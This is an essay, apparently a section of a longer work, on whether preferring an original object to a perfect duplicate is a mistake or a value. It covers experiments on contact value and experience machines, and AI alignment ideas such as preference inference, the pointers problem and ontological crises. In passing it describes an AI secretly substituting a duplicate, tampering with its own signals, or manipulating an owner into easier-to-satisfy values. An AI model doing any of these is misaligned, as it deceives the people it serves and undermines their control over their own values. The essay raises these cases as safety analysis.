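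Thomas's theory is that a connection matters if a person has reason to want it, usually because she admires or loves what it connects her to. It matters more if it is close, and if it involves what she most admires.

| Object | Its history | Contact value |
|---|---|---|
| Hemingway's typewriter | He wrote with it | High for people who admire his books |
| Hemingway's toothbrush | He used it too | Lower, since it has little to do with his writing |
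| A rock that weighs as much as Lincoln did | No suitable connection | None |
| A lamp wrongly thought to be Florence Nightingale's | She never owned it | None from her, whatever its owner believes |
| A grandfather's watch that its wearer doesn't recognise | His grandfather owned it | Some, even though he doesn't know |
| A knife that killed a child | A real connection to the child | Probably none for the parents, who would hate the connection |

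The lamp and watch examples show that Thomas doesn't think value depends only on what people feel. He thinks the watch's wearer would lose something valuable if he accidentally swapped it for an acquaintance's similar one, even if he never found out. By the same reasoning, the ring's owner would lose something if a jeweller secretly switched her ring.

A sweater that an actor once wore also has contact value for a fan. A costume from his best film should have more contact value than a sweater he wore to the shops. A stricter theory might cover only objects connected with relationships and achievements, which would exclude the sweater. But it would also exclude dinosaur bones, and preferring a real bone to a copy does not seem foolish.

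However, an object's history can't justify everything that fans pay for. In Newman and Bloom's experiment, sterilising an admired owner's sweater lowered bids for it, even though sterilising doesn't change who wore it. Part of the price therefore probably depends on a residue that buyers imagine the owner left behind.

Thomas's theory also justifies some preferences that it shouldn't. He says unwelcome connections can make an object worse for someone. If so, a buyer who rejects a house because of the race of the family that once lived there would be right that it is worse for him. Thomas makes exceptions for desires that come from brainwashing or trickery, but people can be prejudiced without having been brainwashed or tricked.

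Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's approach handles this case better because it ties a thing's value to the attitudes appropriate to it. The family did nothing to deserve the buyer's aversion, so the fact that they lived there is not a defect in the house. The preference for the actor's sweater is harder to defend by this standard, since the defence depends on whether he deserves his fans' admiration. The preference for the original ring is justified by this standard if the marriage was worth valuing. If the owner learned that her husband had despised her all along, the ring would still be the one from her wedding, but she would have much less reason to prefer it to the duplicate.

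## How to tell a mistake from a value

The critics and defenders of the ring owner's preference could both be right, but about different people. One woman might want her original wedding ring because it was at her wedding, while another might want it because she thinks her marriage will suffer if she wears a different one. They would make the same choice, so to tell whether it is a mistake, an observer has to find out what would change it. The observer could correct a false belief, switch which object the woman starts with, or tell her where the preference comes from and ask whether she stands by it.

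### Correcting the belief

The belief test checks whether a preference persists once the person accepts that no essence passed into the object. If a fan loses interest in an actor's scarf after accepting that nothing of him remains in it, her interest depended on a false belief. The sterilisation experiments are not quite this test, because they changed the sweater and not people's beliefs about it. In a direct version, researchers would persuade half of a group that touch leaves nothing behind, confirm that they accepted this, and compare their bids with the other half's.

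A preference that persists is harder to interpret. Many of the students who refused the cockroach juice admitted that their reaction was irrational, so a feeling can outlast the belief that would justify it. A belief is also hard to correct when its holder can't put it into words. If the owner has only an essence placeholder, she can agree that there is no residue on her ring or spirit in it, and still suppose that something is there.

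The students would presumably be glad to lose their disgust, but few owners would take a pill that made them indifferent to their wedding rings. The belief test therefore gives a clear result only when the preference disappears, and if it persists, someone still has to ask the person what she thinks of it.

### Switching the starting point

The owner might also prefer the original ring just because she already has it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with unreliable service.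 Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose the other group's service. It is unlikely that so many people already had the arrangement that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test for quantities that can go up or down, such as human intelligence. Someone who thinks raising it would be bad should ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. A ring isn't a quantity, but an observer can apply a similar test by switching which ring the owner has. If she still wanted the original after wearing the duplicate for ten years, status quo bias couldn't explain why.

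If she preferred to keep the duplicate, the result would be ambiguous, because she might have grown attached to it. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap. Because the gifts were random, about half the students should have wanted to trade, but about 90 per cent kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, though, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this needn't be irrational. So it is easier to rule out status quo bias with this test than to establish it.

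### The experience machine in reverse

In the best-known switch of this kind, Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine trading their whole lives for a machine that would give them any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, which would suggest that they care about more than how their experiences feel. Someone who cared only about how her experiences felt would also have no reason to prefer an original ring to a copy she could never detect.

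Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. In his version, as described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different students different descriptions of the life waiting for them outside.

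| Starting point | Life in reality | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| In reality (Nozick's version) | The life they have now | 84% |
| In the machine | No information | 54% |
| In the machine | A maximum security prison | 13% |
| In the machine | A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. He defends much the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that people may also be avoiding risk, and that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

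The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13 per cent figure for the reversed story. That makes the effect look enormous, but those students were choosing between the machine and a prison. Comparing 84 with 54 per cent is fairer, though still rough, because De Brigard didn't ask his own students Nozick's question and each version had only 24 participants. A little over half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside still chose it, although they would be giving up everything familiar.

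Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. About 55 per cent chose the machine. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributed 12 points of the 40-point change from Nozick's version to splitting Boris's life between the machine and reality, another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and the remaining 16 to removing other distractions in the story.

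But Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality for him. The encyclopedia objects that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that they also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. However, Boris gave up no happiness by living in reality in this version, so someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters could still choose it in case she was wrong. The same problem arises when an owner can choose between two rings without giving anything up, so asking what she would give up to have the original is more informative.

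People may also have stayed in De Brigard's machine for the sake of the people they knew there. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection, and Weijers tested it with Americans recruited online. When he offered 140 of them a place in a machine, 42 per cent thought they should accept. Among another 101, who read that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. Reality seems to attract people largely because particular people live there. Someone who cares about particular people has a reason to stay wherever she has known them, so she could choose to stay in both Nozick's case and De Brigard's without being biased. The ring's owner is attached to a particular thing in much the same way.

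In these studies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's experience machine gave reasons that the thought experiment had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. People who refuse a "perfect" duplicate may likewise doubt that it is perfect.

### Asking for a second opinion

The reflection test is whether a person endorses her preference after learning where it comes from. Suppose an owner traced her feeling for the ring to an instinct about germs. If she then wished she could be rid of the feeling, she would be treating it as a mistake by her own standards. If she was still glad to have it, critics would need another reason to call it a mistake.

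Her answer may depend on how they ask. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list evidence that people's judgments of their own values and rationality are unstable. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Whether an owner keeps her preference might therefore depend on whether she heard the case against keepsakes first or last. It would be better to ask her several times, with the arguments in different orders, and to trust her answer only if it stayed the same.

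If a person's answer stays the same after reflection, that shows only that the preference is really hers. A buyer who rejects a house because of the race of the family that lived there might endorse his aversion after long reflection, but that wouldn't make it deserve respect.

### The price of a worn sweater

These tests take trouble, and it would be easier to work out what people value from what they buy. An example with invented numbers shows why this doesn't work. An amateur singer bids $100 for a sweater that a star wore on stage, and $20 for a perfect duplicate. There are at least three explanations:

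- **She values history.** The look and warmth of either sweater are worth $20 to her, and the worn one's past is worth another $80. She bids what each sweater is worth to her.
- **She falsely expects a benefit.** She values only the look and warmth, at $20, but she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that contact with the star's sweater will cure her stage fright. A cure would be worth $160 to her, so she bids 20 + 0.5 × 160 = $100. In fact the sweater can't cure anything.
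- **She values looks but chooses badly.** Each sweater is worth $20 to her, but the estimates in the auction catalogue influence her. She bids halfway between her own valuation and the estimate, which is $180 for the worn sweater and $20 for the duplicate. Her bids are (20 + 180) / 2 = $100 and (20 + 20) / 2 = $20.

All three explanations fit both bids exactly, but they have different consequences for anyone acting on her behalf. Suppose an AI assistant buys her the worn sweater for $90. If she values history, she is $10 better off. If either of the other explanations is right, she has paid $90 for something worth $20 to her.

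More bids under the same conditions would not help, but two changes would.

| What changes | Bid if she values history | Bid if she expects a cure | Bid if the estimate sways her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| She accepts that the sweater can't cure stage fright | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| The catalogue estimates both sweaters at $20 | $100 | $100 | $20 |

We can tell the false hope of a cure from a love of history by correcting the buyer's belief, and a love of history from a habit of following catalogues by changing the estimate. Either change would distinguish the false hope from the habit. A real buyer may well have mixed motives. If the sweater's past were worth $50 to her and the hoped-for cure added $30, her bid would fall by $30, to $70, once she gave up the hope. We can therefore use the belief test to estimate how much of a price depends on a mistake, as well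 as whether any of it does.

### Why simplicity does not help

The two changes settle the matter only because the example allows just three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that there are always others. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what a person wants from what she does. Her wants form a reward function R, which gives a score to every action in every situation. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Both are latent variables, meaning that the computer has to infer them and can never observe them. Her policy π is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward fit her behaviour if

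p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. The singer might care only about the number of ducks in Peru, and have a planner that makes her bid $100 for worn sweaters regardless. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the result holds even if the computer already knows her whole policy.

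The obvious reply is that the duck theory is silly and the computer should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They find that some of the simplest pairs are useless:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the singer |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
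| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these pairs contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also specify her mistakes, such as how far a catalogue estimate moves her bids, so it is longer. Every sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and her plans work against what she wants. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't tell us whether she loves the star's sweater or hates it and is bad at avoiding it.

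Part of the argument is weaker. How simple a description is depends on the programming language, so the result requires a language that is reasonable in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define. They also give only informal arguments that sensible explanations must be long, and call that claim a conjecture. But the opposite pair exists whether or not the conjecture is true, and its existence is enough to show that simplicity alone can't tell a mistake from a value.

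Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. The belief test relies on one such assumption, that a choice based on true beliefs is a better guide to what someone values than a choice based on false ones. Asking the singer what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the system has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. These assumptions are reasonable, and people make them about one another all the time, but they don't all make the same ones. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

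A common assumption in this field is that people choose well apart from random noise, so that the probability of a choice rises with its value:

P(choice) ∝ exp(value of the choice)

This works if errors cancel out, but the singer's errors don't. If catalogues always push her bids up, a system that assumes errors cancel out will conclude that she really values worn sweaters at $100. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues tried a better method, which inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as excessive impatience. To apply it to the sweater, programmers would have to decide that a belief in contagion is an error and include it among the possible biases. A method from 2019 starts by assuming a nearly rational planner, then adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising, but it too begins with an assumption about how rational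 people are.

### Asking a language model

An AI system can start with more than bids. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they might already have learned how people feel about originals. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), GPT models answered Frank Keil's questions about the raccoon and the coffeepot. In one reply, the animal was still a raccoon because its genes hadn't changed, and the coffeepot had become a bird feeder, much as Keil's nine-year-olds thought. In another, the animal was both a skunk and a raccoon.

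Keil's stories are famous, though, and a model may only be recalling what people are supposed to say. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested for this with a classic study of conformity, in which a person hears everyone else give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B conformed 83 per cent of the time when the researchers named the experiment, and never when they didn't. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. A test about originals should therefore use new stories and leave out the names of the studies.

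Models also differ from people in how they price possessions. People usually ask more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy it, a pattern called the endowment effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), every model tested did the reverse under neutral wording. This isn't surprising, because a model has never owned a mug that it might be reluctant to sell. But a system that used such a model to predict how much the owner would want for her ring might guess far too low.

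The wording of a story can matter more to people than to models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes to moral scenarios and compared people's ratings with models' ratings. People thought it was wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while the models rated both as wrong. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones may do better. This matters here because stories about an original and its duplicate can also differ by only a few words about the past.

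These studies concern related judgments, and none of them gives a model the choice between an original and a perfect duplicate. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) deals with sameness, but only the sameness of the models themselves. The researchers trained models on five ideas of what "I" refers to, including the model's weights and a single running instance, each with its own conditions for remaining the same thing. If training can give a model its idea of its own identity, the model's opinion about a duplicate ring could also come from training choices unrelated to how owners feel.

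The belief test would be especially hard to run on simulated people. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models simulated real survey participants and accurately reproduced their confidence in their religious and scientific beliefs. But when the participants and the models heard a trusted expert admit that how something worked was "a mystery", only the participants became less confident in their religious beliefs. The belief test depends on what people do after they change their minds, so a model could match every owner's first bid and still be wrong about which owners would lower it.

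## What an AI should take the preference to refer to

Suppose the ring's owner loses it while swimming in a lake and tells her AI assistant, "I want my ring back." The assistant has an old scan of the ring and can make a perfect duplicate by evening. It could instead hire divers to look for the original, which would cost more and take a week. It first has to work out what she is asking for.

### Four readings of one request

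| What she might want | Would the duplicate do? | Would the original do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything with the same look and use | Yes, and so would a gold-plated imitation that she couldn't tell apart | Yes |
| Anything with the same inner make-up | Yes, but not a gold-plated imitation | Yes |
| The object with that history | No | Yes |
| The object containing a certain essence | No, if copying can't reproduce the essence | Only if the essence exists |

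The owner may never have had to choose among these readings. Without a duplicating machine, the ring from her wedding was also the only one with that exact scratch and those exact atoms, so finding it would have satisfied the first three readings at once. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong says that some concepts are easy to extend to new cases, such as when a car comes in a slightly different colour, but that it can be really unclear what to do after an extreme change in how someone understands the world. The duplicate ring falls somewhere in between, because it separates features that had always come together.

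For words like "water", Putnam's Twin Earth argument counts against the first reading and supports the second, since any sample of H2O is water. But "my ring" refers to one particular object, as "I" refers to one particular person, which supports the third reading.

The argument gives the fourth reading less support than it might seem. Someone in 1750 who wrongly believed that water was an element still referred to H2O when they said "water". Likewise, an owner with a false theory about what makes the ring hers still refers to the ring from her wedding. An assistant that reasoned "there are no essences, so the ring she wants doesn't exist" would have misunderstood her.

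This settles what "my ring" refers to, but not why she wants it. If she wanted the ring only for a spirit inside it, the divers could bring up the right object and still disappoint her. The standard may also vary with the occasion, as it does when people decide what counts as water. An hour before a photo shoot, she might be happy with anything that looks right.

### The pointers problem

The AI researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a model of the world. She observes a few of the variables in this model directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most of them are latent variables, including trees, rings and other people's feelings. Let Z stand for these latent variables and u(Z) for how much she values the world when they take particular values. She chooses the action a that maximises

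E_H[u(Z) | a]

where E_H is the expected value according to her own model. The AI has a different model, with variables Y. To pursue what she values, it needs a function f that translates the state of its model into values for her variables, so that it can maximise

E_AI[u(f(Y)) | a]

The pointers problem is to find f, if it exists, and to say what would make it the right one. The name comes from the way people's latent variables feel to them as if they point to real things.

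Wentworth stresses that people care about the actual state of the world, not just their estimate of it. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if she sees mass graves, but misses a genocide the pictures don't show, so the AI may learn that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. An assistant that learned only from the owner's reactions could make the same mistake with the ring. If it secretly left the duplicate on her bedside table, she would believe she had her ring back, even though the original was still in the lake.

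If the AI's model tracks objects over time, it contains something that corresponds to the ring's history, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to an essence. The AI then has to choose between the owner's model, which includes the essence but may predict the world badly, and its own, which predicts well but has nothing that the essence-based part of her utility could depend on.

Her choices don't reveal how serious this is. Suppose that h is 1 if a ring was at her wedding and 0 if not, that s is 1 if it contains the essence and 0 if not, and that a ring is worth this many dollars to her:

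u = 20 + αh + βs

In her model, the original has both features and the duplicate has neither, so the AI can learn only the sum α + β from her choices. If she would pay $1,000 more for the original, α could be 1,000 and β zero, or α could be zero and β 1,000. In the AI's model, s is zero for every ring, so the original is worth $1,000 more than the duplicate in the first case and no more in the second. This problem can arise even if she is rational. The belief test could separate α from β.

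### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth's example of a variable with no counterpart in the real world is the happiness of ghosts. Someone who values it wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied just to believe they were. What should an AI do for her if there are no ghosts?

If someone wants to please ghosts, perhaps an AI should do nothing, since there are no ghosts to please. Abram Demski accepts this for simple cases in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), but imagines a harder one. A woman's morality is built around pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors, and she uses this to explain why she should be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives. An AI could predict how she would react to learning that the ghosts don't exist, but she might not trust that reaction. She would want help thinking it through.

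She could respond in several ways:

- **Drop the value.** She gives up whatever she had explained by ghosts, including honesty and hard work, and keeps pleasures such as beauty and non-ceremonial dancing.
- **Keep the conduct.** She stops talking about ghosts but still thinks it is wrong to lie.
- **Sort through the values.** She tries to work out what she would have valued anyway, and where the belief in ghosts distorted her values.
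- **Find the nearest real counterpart.** She might, for example, try to do what her ancestors wanted when they were alive.

Demski lists the first three. The fourth is a form of translation, which he treats with caution because a good translation may not exist. If none exists, he wants the AI to recognise the failure rather than adopt the least bad candidate.

A widow might believe that her husband's spirit is in her ring. If she drops the value, the duplicate will do. If she keeps the conduct, she goes on wearing the original, though she may no longer be able to say why. The nearest real counterpart to the spirit is the ring's history with her husband. This seems a good answer for many owners, since that history is presumably why she thought his spirit was in this ring and not another. It works badly for a man who buys Einstein's pen to improve his physics, because the pen's history won't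 help him do that.

People also tend to have several motives at once. Someone who lights incense for ghosts may also like the smell, or like doing what her family has always done. If an AI left her belief in ghosts out of its account of her motives, most of her reasons for lighting the incense might remain.

Demski suggests that an AI should use whatever model the person would trust to track what she cares about. His example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another rather than a single hidden condition. A person who thinks of it as one condition might still trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of it over her own. The ring's owner could likewise trust a video record over her own eyes to say which ring is the original. It is harder to see how she could trust anyone to detect an essence, because if she has only an essence placeholder,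 she has no idea what detecting it well would involve.

### Ontological crises

An AI can have the same difficulty with its own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an ontology as an agent's model of its environment. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its model and its old goal may no longer be well defined. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means.

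Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the programmers care about the world and the agent might tamper with its own signals. Defining the goal this way would also commit an AI to the first reading of the owner's request, under which any ring that looks right will do.

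His alternative is to translate the goal automatically. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that translates each new state into probabilities over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way. The value of a new state is then the expected value of its translation:

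U₁ = U₀ ∘ φ

With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, work out what an action would do there, and translate the result back. Both models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. He chooses φ and ψ to minimise

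Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

De Blanc tested this on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

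### Whether the map can tell the rings apart

De Blanc doesn't discuss duplicates, but his formula shows what would happen to them. Suppose the old model has two states. In one the owner has the original, which is worth 1, and in the other she has the duplicate, which is worth 0. The rings look the same, and nothing the agent does turns one into the other. The result depends on the new model:

| New model | Best map | Value of the original | Value of the duplicate |
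|---|---|---|---|
| One state covers both rings | Divides that state equally between the old ones | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two states, with no observable difference | The correct map ties with its reverse | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Two states, with a record of which ring is which | The correct map | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, let p be the probability that φ assigns to the original. For each action, the only part of the mismatch that depends on p is −ln p − ln(1 − p). This is smallest when p is a half, so the agent ends up indifferent between the rings.

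In the second case, the agent knows that there are two different rings but not which one it is supposed to value. Swapping them in the translation changes none of the predictions, so both maps have a mismatch of zero. Naming the states "original" and "duplicate" doesn't help, because the method is designed to ignore names. A search from random starting values could therefore produce an agent that protects the duplicate.

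A record breaks the tie, because the reversed map predicts that it will read "duplicate" when it actually reads "original". A record that is right 90 per cent of the time is enough, but one that is right half the time is useless. So a map based on predicted observations can identify the original only if the original's history still affects something the agent could observe.

Vanessa Kosoy makes a related argument in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). If two states differ in value but no experiment could ever distinguish them, an agent can't learn which one to aim for. She therefore assigns value only to differences that some experiment could reveal. Under this rule, the two rings would count as different while a witness or a machine log survived, and as equivalent once every trace was gone.

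She also describes a wider class of "semi-instrumental" goals, which can depend on what the agent has already observed. An AI that had watched the original from the lake to the jewellery box could go on valuing it after every outside record was lost. But if the AI forgot what it had seen, it might never be able to tell which ring to value. Kosoy proves results about such goals but reports no experiments. The practical lesson is still that an assistant that makes a duplicate should mark it and keep the record, much as the Van Gogh Museum seals its reproductions.

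### Rescuing what people value

A method of translation doesn't settle whether a value should survive the change of model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that by default it should. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered movement of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that warmth is real and consists of this movement, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth. If one thing turns out to be composed of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first.

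He treats beliefs differently when they rest on a factual mistake. Suppose people had thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. Once they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and ask what in the real world it fits, rather than search for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity.

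An owner with a detailed theory about a spirit in her ring could likewise go back to her attachment to the ring, and she would probably find that the ring's history fits it well enough. It is less clear what to do if the belief in an essence is an intuition that people have from early childhood. Arbital says that people can't go back to a time before such intuitions, so they can only give them up or adapt them. An essence placeholder should be fairly easy to adapt because it specifies so little. For example, "Something about this ring makes it mine" is true if the something is the ring's past.

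Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone doesn't favour rescue. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one who cared about moving particles. He appeals instead to people who are still confused, and thinks most of them would rather keep their values than end up valuing nothing.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that many human values will fit into a much better understanding of the world. Someone who disapproves of betting may find it hard to keep disapproving after concluding that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), he describes two people who object to coercion and come to see the mind as a collection of competing parts. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other also objects when one part of a mind coerces the rest, for example through guilt. They started with nearly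 the same values and learned the same thing, but now disagree.

Two owners could differ in the same way. After giving up the idea of an essence, one might treasure the ring's history while the other might accept the duplicate, and neither would be mistaken. An AI therefore can't work out the answer for one owner from what most owners would say.

Defenders of rescue can point out that people still value one another after learning that they consist of atoms. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because believers in immortal souls may have been replaced by later generations with different beliefs, rather than changing their minds and keeping their values. Wei Dai suggests in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that in practice people keep their old picture of the world and use physics only for certain problems, without translating their values into new models. If so, the owner will go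 on thinking about rings and weddings whatever she learns about atoms, and an AI that expected physics to change her mind would misjudge her.

### Concepts that people and AI systems may not share

Translation would be easier if AI systems already used the same concepts as people. Wentworth and others hope that very different minds will share many concepts, called natural abstractions, because those concepts help any mind make predictions. For example, even an alien might notice that examining one tree reveals something about others.

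*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes researchers in this field for relying on a few examples, such as gases and dogs, and for not distinguishing carefully enough between categories and individuals. It proposes working through both kinds of case, such as balls in general and one ball named Bluey, and dogs in general and one dog named Fido. It lists the cases but doesn't yet do the mathematics.

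Objects with perfect duplicates look like a hard case for the theory. If a wedding ring has a perfect duplicate, knowing which of the two was at the wedding helps predict only what witnesses will say and what records will show. An AI might therefore form an excellent concept of wedding rings and still have little use for a concept of this particular ring.

Rane, Lake and Griffiths found experimental evidence that AI systems and people draw some categories differently. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (2026), they asked both groups odd questions whose answers a model is less likely to have seen in its training data, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. Some models classed "words" as vehicles or clothing, and some classed non-weapons as weapons. The researchers also showed that such mismatches could lead to bad behaviour later on. The study tested categories,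 so it doesn't show how the same models would treat an original and its copy.

A person and an AI can both understand every word of a request and still have different things in mind. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person pictures bold shapes and very little text, while the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. The paper proposes ways for the two to notice and repair such differences as they work, with examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing. "I want my ring back" is just as open to misunderstanding, since the person may mean the original ring while the AI assumes a duplicate will do. This misunderstanding would be harder to notice than the one about the poster, because the duplicate looks exactly like the original.

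### Substitute, preserve, correct or ask

The assistant can choose from four main policies. Nobody appears to have tested them against one another with real owners, so the case for each rests on argument.

| Policy | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the duplicate | She cares about look, use or make-up | She loses what she wanted, perhaps without knowing |
| Preserve or recover the original | She cares about its history | She pays for a search she didn't need |
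| Correct her belief | A false belief is costing her something | The AI talks her out of a value that didn't depend on the belief |
| Ask her | She can say what she wants | She doesn't know, or the wording sways her |

An invented example shows why asking is often worthwhile. Suppose the search costs $300, and the original is worth $1,000 more to her than the duplicate if she cares about its history, but nothing extra if she doesn't. The assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she cares. Compared with handing over the duplicate, searching without asking gains her 0.6 × 1,000 − 300 = $300 on average. If the assistant asks first and searches only if she cares, the average gain is 0.6 × (1,000 − 300) = $420, which is $120 more. If the chance that she cares were only 10 per cent, searching without asking would lose her $200 on average, but asking first would still gain her $70.

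The calculation assumes that she gives a reliable answer, which is more likely if the assistant describes the actual choice, including the price and the wait, than if it asks whether she believes in essences. If it can't reach her, it should avoid doing anything irreversible. For example, if it has both rings, it can keep them until she decides instead of melting down the original.

Correcting a belief is different from replacing a preference. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person give up her most important goals and the people she loves, but raise her lifetime well-being. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't try to remove the owner's attachment to the original just because she would be easier to please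 if she liked duplicates.

An assistant might have an incentive to talk the owner out of wanting the original, since that would save the $300 search. Demski warns that an AI which aims to satisfy human values may manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy. The safer course is to tell her the truth when she asks, or when a false belief is about to harm her, and then let her draw her own conclusion. If a man is about to spend his savings on a pen because he thinks it will improve his physics, the assistant should tell him it won't. It doesn't need to bring up the subject of spirits with a widow who finds comfort in her ring, unless she asks.

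Sometimes the assistant can't provide what the person wants. Arbital introduces a related idea, extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew all the facts), by asking whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is no orange juice. It would be better to tell them there is none and offer the lemonade. If the divers don't find the ring, the assistant can tell the owner that it is lost and offer her the duplicate, making clear that it is a duplicate.
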